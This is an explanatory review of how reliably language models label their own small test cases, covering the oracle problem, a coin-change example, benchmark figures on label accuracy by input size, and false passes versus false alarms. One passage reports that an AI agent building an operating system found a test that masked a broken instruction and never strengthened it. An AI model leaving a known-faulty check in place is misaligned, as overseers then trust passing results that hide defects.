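# Can language models label their own small test cases? The reliability of self-generated expected outputs

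## What a self-labelled test case is and why it is kept small

A test case is an input to a program, paired with the output that a correct program must give for it. This expected output is the test case's label. For a function that returns the larger of two numbers, one test case is the input 3 and 8 with the label 8. Programmers have long written test cases by hand, which is slow. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which unit tests, the tests of a single function or class, can take up more than 15% of development time.

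Large language models can write programs from a description in ordinary language, and test cases for those programs. A test case's label, or expected output, is self-generated if the model that wrote the program also writes the label without a trusted solution to take it from. This saves people the work of labelling, but a wrong label looks like a right one, and a model that relies on it may break a correct program or accept a faulty one.

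### The oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output is right. The term goes back to William Howden's work in 1978. In the simplest tests, the oracle just compares the output with the label, and the hard part is getting the label. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year and returns "false" for 1900. To judge that answer, the tester must already know that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400.

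Anybody can look up the rule for leap years, but for most programs nobody has the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. This is called the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, notes that researchers have spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, with much success, but that work does not supply the correct outputs. A short script can produce a million inputs in seconds, but labelling them all correctly takes a program that already solves the problem, which is what the programmer was trying to write.

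Researchers who study the accuracy of labels avoid this circularity by grading each label against the output of a reference solution, a program they know to be correct. They have a reference solution because they pick problems that somebody has already solved, but a programmer working on a new problem does not have one.

Elaine Weyuker argued in 1980 that a complete oracle seldom exists in practice and that testers make do with incomplete ones, for instance by rejecting a result that is far too large to be true. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay by the testing teacher Cem Kaner, treats every oracle as a heuristic, a tool that helps a tester decide and sometimes misleads. Compilers and test runners show whether a test builds and runs, but a test that runs without error can still expect the wrong number. Chu and colleagues reviewed 178 publications on tests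 written by language models and found that this feedback helps make tests executable, but that how much it helps make the oracle correct varies by setting.

### Six small tests for a coin program

Suppose a program has to find the fewest coins that add up to a given amount, with an unlimited supply of coins worth 1, 3 and 4. An obvious method is the greedy one, which takes the largest coin that fits, subtracts its value from the amount, and repeats until nothing remains.

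| Amount | Greedy choice | Greedy answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1+1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4+1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4+1+1 | 3 | 2 (3+3) |

The greedy program is right for the amounts 1 to 5 and wrong for 6, so 6 is the smallest test that exposes the error. Kozen and Zaks (1991), in *Optimal Bounds for the Change-Making Problem*, use the same coins, 1, 3 and 4, to show that the greedy method can fail. They also prove that if it fails for some set of coins, the smallest amount it gets wrong is larger than the third-smallest coin plus 1 and smaller than the sum of the two largest coins. Here those bounds are 5 and 7, so the smallest failure must be 6.

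The upper bound, the more surprising of the two, means that if the greedy method were right for every amount below 7, it would be right for every amount. The proof is by induction. From 7 upwards, one can subtract both the largest coin and some coin of an optimal solution and still have a non-negative amount left, and correctness at the smaller amounts then carries over to the larger one. Testing a greedy program on the six amounts from 1 to 6 is therefore enough to show whether it is right for every amount.

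The theorem strongly supports using small tests, but it applies only to greedy programs. A program that stores its results in a table with room for only a thousand amounts would pass all six tests and fail on larger amounts. How large a test must be also depends on the problem. With coins worth 1, 100 and 101, the greedy method first fails at 200, where it uses a hundred coins instead of two. With American coins of 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 cents, it never fails, so no test on those coins would distinguish it from a correct program. For most programming tasks, nobody has proved a bound of this sort, and people who choose small inputs have to assume that those inputs will reveal the fault.

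The scheme built on that bet runs as follows.

1. Choose a few small inputs, here the amounts 1 to 6.
2. Write a label for each: 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2.
3. Run the program on every input and compare its output with the label.
4. If an output differs, give the model the input, the output and the label, ask for a revised program, and return to step 3.
5. Once every test passes, or the allotted rounds run out, use the program on large inputs.

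Steps 3 and 4 form a self-correction loop. In the coin example, the greedy program passes five tests and fails the sixth, so the model gets feedback that its program returned 3 for the amount 6 when the expected output was 2. A good repair is to build up from smaller amounts. The fewest coins for any amount is one more than the smallest count among the amounts that are 1, 3 and 4 lower. For 6, these are 5, 3 and 2, which need 2, 1 and 2 coins, so the answer is 1 + 1 = 2. The same rule works for an amount of 6,002, where the repaired program returns 1,501 and the greedy one returns 1,502.

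A reader could not tell which of those last two numbers is correct, which is why the labelled inputs are kept small. The greedy program also fails at 10, 14, 18 and every fourth amount after that, so a large test could expose it too, but somebody would have to label that test. A person can label the test for 6 by writing down all four ways to make it out of these coins and picking the shortest, whereas there are 451 ways to make 100.

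### What right labels are worth

Mittal, Kartik and colleagues (2024) tried the scheme in *PuzzleBench* with labels they had good reason to trust. Their benchmark consists of 31 puzzles and search problems, such as sudoku, graph colouring and knapsack packing. Most are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large instance quickly. The benchmark was later renamed FCoReBench, for first-order combinatorial reasoning, and expanded to 40 problems, according to its abstract. The results described here are from the first version.

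Each problem came with written rules, 15 small solved instances, and 20 to 50 test instances that were typically larger. The researchers reworded the rules and hid the puzzles' names so that a model could not simply recall a known solution. In their main method, Puzzle-LM, the model wrote a program that translated any instance into logical constraints and passed them to Z3, a constraint solver. They ran the program on the solved instances. If it crashed, timed out or gave a wrong answer, they showed the model the error and the instance that caused it, plus the expected solution if the answer was wrong, and the model wrote a new program.

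With GPT-4-Turbo, a model from early 2024, the first program solved 60.48% of the test instances, averaged over the problems. This rose to 71.69% after one round of feedback and 80.98% after four. (The running text gives the gain as 25.36%, but the difference in the tables is 20.5 percentage points.) The same model writing ordinary Python programs without a solver went from 48.51% to 59.80%. The model is too old for these results to reflect what models can do now, but they still show how much a handful of correct labels can improve performance when everything else stays fixed.

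It took remarkably few. With a single solved example for feedback, accuracy after four rounds was already 75.75%, about three-quarters of the whole gain. Four examples brought it to 79.54% and seven to 80.98%, and ten did no better than seven. Mittal and colleagues tried no numbers in between, so the gains may have stopped a little before seven, and the plateau is an average over one set of problems. Still, if labels are costly, it is encouraging that the first one does most of the work. (It is also a little alarming, since a loop that leans so heavily on one label has nothing to set against it if the label is wrong.)

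The researchers also used the labels to choose among finished programs. They ran the whole procedure five times for each problem and kept the program that did best on the solved examples, which raised accuracy to 93.55%. This selection did not require the model to understand its mistakes.

GPT-4-Turbo solved 8 of the 31 problems perfectly without feedback and another 17 with it. In binairo, a puzzle in which one fills a grid with two symbols, its first program misstated the rule that all rows and all columns must differ, and the solved examples revealed the mistake. The other 6 problems stayed below 100% in every round of every run. Several of them involve paths, such as finding a route that visits every point of a network once. The model could not express the existence of a path as constraints, and a failed test shows that a program is wrong but not how to fix it.

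The researchers also compared methods as the instances grew, though only for three puzzles: sudoku, sujiko and magic squares. Accuracy fell sharply with size when the model had to write the answer itself, but much less when it wrote a program. When the plain Python programs did become less accurate, it was often because the model had written a search that was too slow to finish in time on a large grid. Small tests almost never reveal this fault, because a program that tries every possibility still gets the right answer for the amount 6 instantly.

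This contrast between answers and programs makes the scheme attractive, because a program that gets the rule right on small cases can apply it to large ones. But the labels all came from outside the model. Mittal and colleagues generated the solved instances with scripts where they could, and human experts made the rest by hand. If the model labelled the instances itself by reasoning in text, it would be using the same method that broke down as the puzzles grew. This could still work if the instances are small enough for that reasoning to be reliable, but how far that holds has to be measured.

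### Where a label gets its authority

We can ask what justifies a label before asking how often it is right. Mughal and Bilal sorted 83 studies of test oracles that involve language models by this question and distinguished seven sources of authority. The middle column applies each source to the claim that the amount 6 needs two coins.

| Source of authority | What stands behind "6 needs 2 coins" | Studies with this as main source |
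|---|---|---|
| Specification | A written statement of the task | 35 |
| Current implementation | What the present program returns, or its existing tests | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | Nothing outside the model | 17 |
| A person | Criteria or a decision supplied for this judgment | 7 |
| Another implementation | A second coin program that returns 2 | 5 |
| An earlier version | What the last release returned | 2 |
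| Implicit signs | The program did not crash or return nonsense | 0 |

Four of the studies use implicit signs, but only as a supporting source. These signs could not distinguish 3 from 2 here, since both are well-formed answers.

Self-generated labels can belong to more than one row of this table. A model might run the program under test and copy down its output. The label is then only as reliable as that program, so it can help detect later changes but not a fault that is already there. If the greedy program wrongly returns 3, the label becomes 3 and the test passes. The model might instead write several programs and use the answer they agree on. Mughal and Bilal count this under "another implementation" but regard it as the weakest form, because programs from one model are less independent of each other than programs from different teams.

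In the most common picture, though, the model reads the task and reasons its way to the output. Under the rule that Mughal and Bilal apply, a verdict derives from a specification if it rests on an explicit description of the intended behaviour that a person could inspect. "Find the fewest coins from 1, 3 and 4" is such a description, so the label has the most respectable kind of authority in the table. This classification is a bit generous, because the model works out the answer, 2, internally and may make a mistake. Mughal and Bilal define trust as what someone can cite in defence of a verdict when it is challenged, and they state that they did not measure error rates. For self-generated labels, both the basis for the verdict and the error rate matter. A good specification makes it possible to show that a label is wrong, but somebody or something still has to check it.

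### False alarms and false passes

Suppose the model wrongly labels the amount 6 with 3. A correct program returns 2 and fails the test because the label is wrong, which is a false alarm. The greedy program returns 3 and passes. It also passes the other tests here, so the result is a false pass, meaning that a faulty program passes every test in the set. The same wrong label causes both errors and makes the faulty program look better than the correct one.

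A false pass can happen even when every label is correct. If the model labels only the amounts 1 to 5 and gets them all right, the greedy program passes all five tests. Label accuracy, the share of labels that match a correct program's output, is then 100%, but the tests miss the fault. Label accuracy alone is therefore not enough to judge a set of tests, because the inputs also have to trigger the fault.

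Kaner's essay also uses the term "false alarm", and it calls a false pass a "miss", the belief that a program passed although it did something wrong. Barr and colleagues draw the same distinction by comparing an oracle with a "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right verdict. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, which rules out false passes, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, which rules out false alarms. They add that an oracle cannot, in general, be both.

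Papers use the term "false negative" in opposite senses. In *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), a true positive is a test that fails and should fail. "Positive" here means that a fault was detected, so a false negative would be a fault that the test missed (a false pass). If a set of tests is instead treated as a filter that picks out correct programs, "positive" means that a program was accepted, and a false negative is a correct program that the tests rejected (a false alarm). Both conventions are reasonable, but a reader who carries a false-negative rate from one paper to another without checking the convention may get the conclusion backwards.

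Studies report false passes much more often than false alarms. Of the 83 studies in Mughal and Bilal's review, 38 report oracles too weak to catch the faults they should, which lead to false passes, and 11 report oracles so strict that they reject correct behaviour. As Mughal and Bilal note, these figures count the studies that mention each problem, not how often it occurs. False alarms may well be more common where a test demands one exact output and the model has to work out that output.

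A false pass is also the harder of the two to notice in a self-correction loop, because it gives the model no failure to investigate. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an operating system written entirely by an AI agent. It traces 12 of the project's defects to the tests rather than the product, and ranks a false pass as the most dangerous result an oracle can produce, because the agent trusts it. The test runner silently skipped one test that had no expected result on file. Another test, which checked memory pointers, kept passing while a multiplication instruction was broken, because it used the same wrong formula to write the data and to read it back. The agent found that weakness while looking for the multiplication fault but never strengthened the test.

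## How label accuracy changes with the size of the problem

The case for small tests depends on a language model labelling small inputs correctly more often than large ones. The evidence mostly supports this, but much of it comes from a related task that is usually easier than labelling, so it can overstate the accuracy of self-generated labels.

### Two tasks that look alike

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests models on two tasks, using problems from programming contests. In code execution, a model receives a program and an input and predicts what the program will return. In test output prediction, the only one of the two tasks that is labelling, it receives a description of the problem and an input and predicts what a correct program would return.

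The correct answer in code execution differs from the correct label whenever the program is faulty. If a model is given the greedy coin program and the amount 6, the correct answer in code execution is 3, which the program returns, but the correct label is 2. The execution prompt in LiveCodeBench includes an instruction to give the output "even if the function is incorrect or incomplete".

| Model (all from 2024) | Label from a description | Output of given code, answer only | Output of given code, steps written out |
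|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 39.1% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April) | 66.1% | 45.9% | 83.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58.7% | 36.5% | 80.1% |

GPT-4o got 91.0% of the outputs right when it had the code and wrote out each step, but only 68.9% of the labels. The comparison is rough because the tests differed. For code execution, Jain and colleagues removed programs that ran for many steps or did heavy arithmetic. For labelling, they used the example inputs from the problem statements, which contest organisers choose so that people can follow them. The labelling prompt also did not tell the model to work step by step, which may have lowered its accuracy.

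*The Program Testing Ability of Large Language Models for Code* (Xiong, Guo and Chen, 2023) used the same 164 short Python problems throughout and varied the information in the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote three test cases at a time for each problem. With only the description, 66% of its test cases were correct. This rose to 71% when the prompt also contained a correct program and fell to 59% when it contained programs by four much weaker models, which solve only 7% to 15% of these problems at the first attempt. The model chose its own inputs each time, so the inputs may have differed in difficulty. Still, faulty programs seem to have lowered accuracy more than correct ones raised it.

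Code execution is still part of labelling. Once a model has understood the rule, it has to apply it to the input, which often takes many steps. A model that loses track of the steps in a procedure it can read will probably also do so in one it has to devise. It can sometimes avoid the procedure, for instance by listing the four ways to make the amount 6. Results on code execution are therefore useful for studying how errors grow with size, but they don't measure label accuracy.

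### The same program on a shorter and a longer input

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) is the most careful recent comparison of sizes. Its benchmark has 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to hard contest problems. Each case pairs a program with two inputs, one of which makes it run longer. The correct answers came from running the programs, which the models could not do because they had no tools.

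Each case has four questions. Two are about the program's final output, one for the shorter input and one for the longer. The other two are about the values of selected variables on the longer input, one partway through a loop and one just after it ends. In one case, the program reads a string of zeros and ones and keeps a running count of the substrings that meet a logical condition. The answer is 9 for the shorter input, which has five characters, and 251,502 for the longer one, which has 1,002.

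The researchers tested four models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning before the answer, which makes seven settings.

| Setting | Output, shorter input | Output, longer input | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3, reasoning | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
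| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These figures leave out 49 requests that returned no response. Counting those as wrong lowers no figure by more than a point.

On the longer inputs, the share of wrong answers in the best setting more than tripled, from 7% to 23%. With reasoning on, the gap between the best and worst models also grew, from 11 points on the shorter inputs to 33 points on the longer ones. A model that is nearly as good as the best one on small cases may therefore be much worse on larger ones.

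Reasoning made an even larger difference than size. Over all four questions, it raised accuracy by 33 percentage points for Qwen, 50 for GPT and 55 for DeepSeek. The comparison uses each provider's own settings, which allow different amounts of computation, but a difference this large leaves little doubt that a model should reason before it writes a label. Even with reasoning, a model that labelled six inputs with 93% accuracy and independent errors would get all six right only about 65% of the time.

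Because both inputs go to the same program, the researchers could also count how individual answers changed. They made 2,397 comparisons on the Python programs, each pairing one case with one setting. With the longer input, 528 right answers became wrong and 147 wrong answers became right, a net loss of 15.9 percentage points in accuracy. With reasoning on, the counts were 339 and 26, so 121 of the 147 improvements came from settings without reasoning. Those settings were wrong most of the time, and perhaps some of their improvements were luck.

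The researchers warn that the gap may not be due to trace length (the number of steps a program executes) alone, because a longer input can also send the program down different branches, produce larger numbers and require a longer answer. They did not run a version that changed only the number of repetitions. They also kept only one answer per question, so they could not measure how much a model's answers vary between attempts.

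An exploratory analysis in the same paper covers 8,721 predictions on 313 Python programs and accounts for the amount of data in memory. Each doubling of the trace raised the odds of an error by about 5%, with an uncertainty interval from a 1% decrease to an 11% increase. This small estimate does not show that length hardly matters, because the analysis gives each of the four questions its own baseline, which removes the average difference between shorter and longer inputs. It mostly compares different programs on the same question, and a long run of a simple program can be easier to predict than a short run of a difficult one.

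Difficulty varied widely by program. Thirty of the 400 cases use one library routine that finds the minimum-cost flow through a network. The best of the seven settings answered 6 of its 120 questions on this routine correctly, and the other six got none right. The routine was too hard even at the smallest input sizes in the benchmark.

### Accuracy by the number of decisions

Size can also mean the number of decisions a program makes as it runs. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) counts a decision each time a loop moves to another item or the program checks a condition. A loop that contains an "if" with two conditions makes three decisions in each repetition, so it makes six in two repetitions.

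Fourteen models received short Python functions from CRUXEval, a standard code-execution benchmark, with the original inputs and up to ten altered inputs per function. Eleven were small open-weight models, which pull down the averages.

| Decisions on the path | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | 58.5% |
| 2–3 | 55.5% |
| 4 | 47.5% |
| 5 | 45.2% |
| 6–7 | 48.1% |
| 8–10 | 48.5% |
| 11–15 | 48.4% |
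| 16–27 | 44.8% |
| 28–613 | 33.7% |

Accuracy fell as the number of decisions rose to four, stayed roughly level from four to 27, and then dropped again. Spiess and colleagues did not explain the plateau. Each row covers a different mix of programs, so the functions that make ten decisions may be easier in other ways than those that make five. The overall association between the number of decisions and accuracy was statistically clear but weak.

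Only Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers tended to come from paths with more decisions. The model got 99.3% of the outputs right, so this association depends on only about fifty errors, and a few awkward short functions could produce it. It is safer to conclude that these functions were too easy for Gemini 3 Pro to reveal a decline than that extra decisions helped it. The paired benchmark used longer programs and found a decline in every model with reasoning on.

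The altered inputs matter for labelling because a new test case usually needs an input that nobody has published. GPT-5.2 got 99.1% right on the original inputs but only 79.6% on the altered ones, and it got every altered input right for just 56% of the functions. The nominally weaker GPT-5 Nano scored 96.6% on the altered inputs. Spiess and colleagues suggest that Nano may be a compressed model that generalises better as a result. But they used each model's default settings, so the gap could also be due to a difference in how much the models reason by default.

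When an altered input made the function crash, GPT-5.2 named the right error only 15% of the time, mostly because the prompt had not listed errors as a possible answer. Once the prompt mentioned errors and included an example, GPT-5.2's accuracy on these inputs rose to 81%, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 49% to 98%. It therefore helps to include "this raises an error" as an acceptable label when asking for labels on unusual inputs, such as an empty list. However, a prompt that mentioned both errors and data types lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on ordinary inputs from 81% to 76%, partly because the model now predicted errors that did not occur.

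Models have improved quickly at predicting the output of short program executions. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models released between November 2023 and March 2025. It tested them on original programs and on versions with a small change, such as a minus in place of a plus, that altered the output. Earlier models often gave the original program's output for the changed version, as if they were recalling it instead of working through the code. The newest reasoning models were nearly perfect on both versions.

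### Labels written from a description

The figures for labelling itself are older. Li and Yuan (2024), in *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators*, asked four models to write complete test cases from a problem description with the usual examples removed. They kept up to five test cases per problem and checked each against a known correct solution. The table gives the results for prompts with one worked example.

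| Model | 164 easier problems (HumanEval) | 39 harder problems (LeetCode-hard) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.0% | 39.0% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 67.1% | 28.7% |
| StarChat | 41.1% | 12.3% |

Every model lost more than 25 percentage points. Most of the wrong test cases had a valid input but a wrong label, and few inputs crashed or stalled the correct program. Even on the harder problems, GPT-4's inputs made the correct solution execute 88% of its lines on average.

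The drop in accuracy on harder problems may come from larger inputs as well as more complicated rules. Li and Yuan's prompt asked for "large scale" tests along with basic and edge cases, so their results probably understate how accurately GPT-4 could have labeled inputs for hard problems if they had been chosen to be easy.

In *DuET*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the difficulty of a problem from that of an input. They used labelling tests from LiveCodeBench, where the inputs are fixed, and took the most common of ten labels predicted by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. When they grouped the tests by the contest organisers' difficulty rating for the problem, 39.0% of the labels were right on easy problems, 35.3% on medium ones and 18.2% on hard ones. They then grouped the same tests by the difficulty of the input, measured by how often programs written by GPT-4 Turbo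 gave the right output for it. Accuracy was 35.3% on easy inputs, 40.9% on medium ones and 23.7% on hard ones.

Label accuracy was lowest on the hard tests in both groupings, but the order of easy and medium changed. There were only 76 tests, so the difference between those two may be noise. It is still useful to separate the difficulty of a problem from the difficulty of an input, because a hard problem can have an easy input. For example, finding the shortest route through a large network is difficult, but the answer is obvious when the network has two points and one road.

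Han and colleagues also measured how label accuracy changed with the number of steps. GPT-4 Turbo wrote an informal outline of a solution and then followed it in text. Up to about 100 executed lines, following the outline often gave better labels than running a program the model had written. On longer runs, this method became less accurate, and running the program was more reliable. A hundred lines is more than enough for small tests, but the figure is an average for one model, and labels for shorter runs can still be wrong.

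In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo fails on a seven-digit input. The task is to find how many digits one must delete from 2245047 to make it divisible by 25. The answer is 2, since deleting the last two digits leaves 22450. The model had written a correct outline, but while following it, the model claimed that the number ended in two zeros, though it contains only one, and concluded that no deletion was needed. A person would probably spot the error at once, because a number ending in 47 is not divisible by 25.

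Han and colleagues note that the labelling part of LiveCodeBench does not yet support newer models, so their results by difficulty come from models that are now about two years old. Current models are much better at executing given code, and their labels have probably improved too. But it is not known how much they have improved on hard problems. The 93.0% from the paired benchmark does not measure this, because those models were given the correct procedure.

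### How small errors add up

In a simple model, label accuracy should depend on problem size. Suppose a label takes n independent steps to work out, each step is right with probability r, and any mistake makes the label wrong. The label is then right with probability r^n.

| Accuracy of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Steps possible at 95% label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 5 |
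| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 51 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 513 |

A model that is right 99% of the time at each step will get a 100-step label wrong more often than right. The last column comes from solving r^n = 0.95 for n. Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth allows about ten times as many steps, so better models can safely label larger cases, but there is still a limit.

Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to execute programs one step at a time. In *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, they report the accuracy of both single steps and the final output.

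| What the model writes at each step | Step accuracy | Average steps | r^n predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current state after each line | 96.3% | 8.3 | 73% | 73.3% |
| Current state after each low-level instruction | 98.8% | 38.8 | 63% | 73.5% |
| Running history of all states | 86.4% | 10.8 | 21% | 78.7% |

The prediction is almost exact for the first row, 10 points too low for the second, and far off for the third. Using the average number of steps is enough to make it too pessimistic. At 99% accuracy per step, an equal mix of 10-step and 100-step programs gives an average accuracy of 64%, while a single program of the average length, 55 steps, gives 58%.

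Errors also cluster in certain programs. Suppose half of all programs contain only steps that the model always gets right, and the other half contain steps that it gets right 98% of the time. The average step accuracy is 99%, but after 100 steps the model is right on 57% of the programs, rather than the 37% expected if every step had 99% accuracy. Clustering probably explains most of the third row. If the model carries a mistake forward, it can get many later steps wrong, but it still gets only one program wrong. Some mistakes don't affect the result, such as a wrong value for a variable that the program never uses again.

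The results by number of decisions also don't fit the model. Accuracy fell from 58.5% at about one decision to 48.1% at about six. If each further decision had reduced accuracy by the same proportion, it would have been about 27% at 21 decisions, but Spiess and colleagues measured 44.8% in that range.

The paired benchmark fits r^n even less well. Under r^n, a fall from 93.0% to 77.0% corresponds to an input that takes 3.6 times as many steps. In the example with zeros and ones, which may not be typical, the longer input takes 200 times as many repetitions of the loop, so r^n predicts that a model with 93% accuracy on the shorter input would almost never get the longer one right. But a capable model does not have to execute each repetition. It may recognise the algorithm or find a formula, and the longer string in that example is "01" repeated 501 times. The researchers mention such shortcuts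 and say that one cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a model used them.

As an estimate of label accuracy, r^n also leaves out the chance that the model misreads the problem. If the model interprets the rule correctly with probability q, label accuracy is closer to q × r^n. Smaller inputs bring r^n close to 1 but do little to raise q. If a model takes "fewest coins" to mean "fewest kinds of coin", it will label the amount 2 with 1, because two coins of value 1 are one kind of coin. A misreading like this affects many labels at once, so agreement between the labels doesn't show that they are correct.

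### Tests that expose faults

If label accuracy were all that mattered, the best inputs would be trivial ones. The amounts 1 to 5 are easy to label, and the greedy coin program passes all of them. Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, studied this conflict with three measures:

- The attack rate is the share of tests whose input makes the faulty program return something different from a correct one.
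- Output accuracy is the share of tests with a correct label.
- The joint score is the share of tests that achieve both.

The running example is a function that should return the next palindrome after a number. The faulty version works only for multiples of 10. The input 120 with the label 121 is a correct test, but the faulty version passes it. The input 123 with the label 131 exposes the fault. If a model chose 123 and labelled it 132, the test would count towards the attack rate but not towards output accuracy.

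The researchers collected 170 faulty programs that still passed between 50% and 95% of a thorough set of tests, so their faults were subtle. Each model wrote tests in two ways. In the first, it was given only the description and wrote any valid test. In the second, it was also given the faulty program and tried to write a test that the program would fail.

| Model | Aim | Attack rate | Output accuracy | Joint score | Accuracy when the input exposes the fault |
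|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Any test | 26.3% | 57.3% | 13.5% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Break the program | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Any test | 25.3% | 47.3% | 11.4% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Break the program | 52.0% | 48.4% | 29.4% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | Any test | 23.9% | 57.3% | 17.3% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | Break the program | 54.5% | 60.4% | 33.3% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Any test | 24.3% | 63.5% | 17.8% | 73% |
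| DeepSeek V3 | Break the program | 54.3% | 58.0% | 33.3% | 61% |

The last column follows from the others, by dividing the joint score by the attack rate.

When Qwen2.5 7B generated inputs meant to break the program, its attack rate rose by 13.5 points but its output accuracy fell by 16.5 points, so the share of useful tests hardly changed. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the inputs most likely to expose a fault are difficult edge cases, which are also harder to label.

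Their results for larger models support this much less. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 32B more than doubled their attack rates and became slightly more accurate. DeepSeek V3 lost 5.5 points of accuracy but nearly doubled its joint score. The last column shows that when GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 wrote ordinary tests, their labels were more accurate on the inputs that exposed a fault than on the rest. The conflict between the two aims may therefore mainly affect small models.

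Qwen2.5 7B may also have been less accurate because its prompt included the faulty program it was trying to break, which could have misled it about the rule. GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels similarly got worse when Xiong and colleagues showed it faulty code. One could test this explanation by letting the model choose a breaking input, then having it label that input in a fresh session without the program.

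Training helped the smaller models on both measures. The researchers' method, UTGen, fine-tunes a model on fault-exposing tests whose labels come from a correct solution. After training, Qwen2.5 7B had an attack rate of 42.0%, an output accuracy of 58.0% and a joint score of 20.2%. The trained 32B version had a joint score of 34.7%, slightly higher than GPT-4o's, but about two in three of the 32B model's tests missed the fault or had a wrong label.

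### Do small inputs expose most faults?

A small input can expose a fault. In the palindrome example, 123 exposes the fault and 120 does not, although both have three digits. The small-scope hypothesis, which the computer scientist Daniel Jackson popularised with his design-checking tool Alloy, is that most faults show up on some small input. If so, a tester who tries every input up to a modest size should catch most faults.

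Andoni, Daniliuc and colleagues tested the claim in *Evaluating the "Small Scope Hypothesis"* (2003). They planted small faults in code for data structures, such as search trees, and exposed almost all of them by running the code on every structure up to a small size. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan and colleagues examined 198 real failures in five systems that spread data or work over many computers, and found that three computers were enough to reproduce 98% of them. For greedy coin programs, the theorem by Kozen and Zaks proves the hypothesis.

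Tests written by language models provide weaker evidence. Li and Yuan had another model write 20 faulty programs for each easier problem and checked how many failed at least one of up to five tests written by GPT-4. On average, 83% did. This probably overstates how well the inputs worked, because a wrong label also makes a faulty program fail. The measure includes no correct programs, which would also fail a test with a wrong label.

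The main difficulty for self-generated labels is that the model has to label every small input. Under the hypothesis, some small input exposes the fault, but any particular handful of small inputs may miss it. If the input is a list of up to three integers, each from 0 to 3, there are already 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 possible inputs. Andoni and colleagues could check outputs automatically, so extra inputs added almost no work. A model that labels 85 inputs with 93% accuracy will get about six wrong, and a correct program will fail on each of those. A smaller set contains fewer wrong labels but is more likely to miss the fault, so the best size depends on how accurate the labels are.

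Some faults appear only with large inputs. Slowness is one, which is why Jain and colleagues included several large tests for the contest programs in LiveCodeBench. These tests can reveal slowness even without labels, since the tester only has to check whether the program finishes in time.

Overflow is a less obvious exception. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, where the largest possible value is 2,147,483,647 and a larger result wraps round to a negative number. In 2006 the software engineer Joshua Bloch reported that the binary search in Java's standard library had contained this fault for about nine years. The program found the middle of a list by adding two positions and halving the sum. The sum could overflow only in lists of about a billion items or more, so tests on small lists could not have exposed the fault.

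Other overflow faults need a large number but not a long input. If a 32-bit program adds 2,000,000,000 and 2,000,000,000, it may return −294,967,296. The correct label is 4,000,000,000, which a model can work out in a single step. A good set of tests can therefore include extreme values, provided that the labels remain easy to derive.

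## Ways for a model to produce the expected output

A label copied from the output of the program under test can never expose a fault in that program, so a useful label has to be produced independently of it. The methods below range from working out the answer in text to writing a second program that solves the problem differently. They differ in how much compute they need and in the errors they tend to produce. None of them protects against a misread problem statement, because the same model reads the statement each time.

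Most of the direct comparisons use models from 2023 and 2024, so they are better evidence of how the methods differ than of how accurate current models' labels are.

### Predicting the output in text

In direct prediction, the model reads the description and an input, reasons about the rule, and writes the output without running anything. One request can cover a single input or several complete test cases. Because no code is involved, a bug can't make the label wrong. Errors are usually reasoning mistakes, which become more likely as inputs grow.

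Choosing the inputs first and labelling them afterwards may help. When Li and Yuan had GPT-4 Turbo label one input at a time instead of writing whole test cases, its accuracy on hard problems rose from 58.0% to 61.5%. That is only about seven more correct tests out of 195, so the gain could be due to chance.

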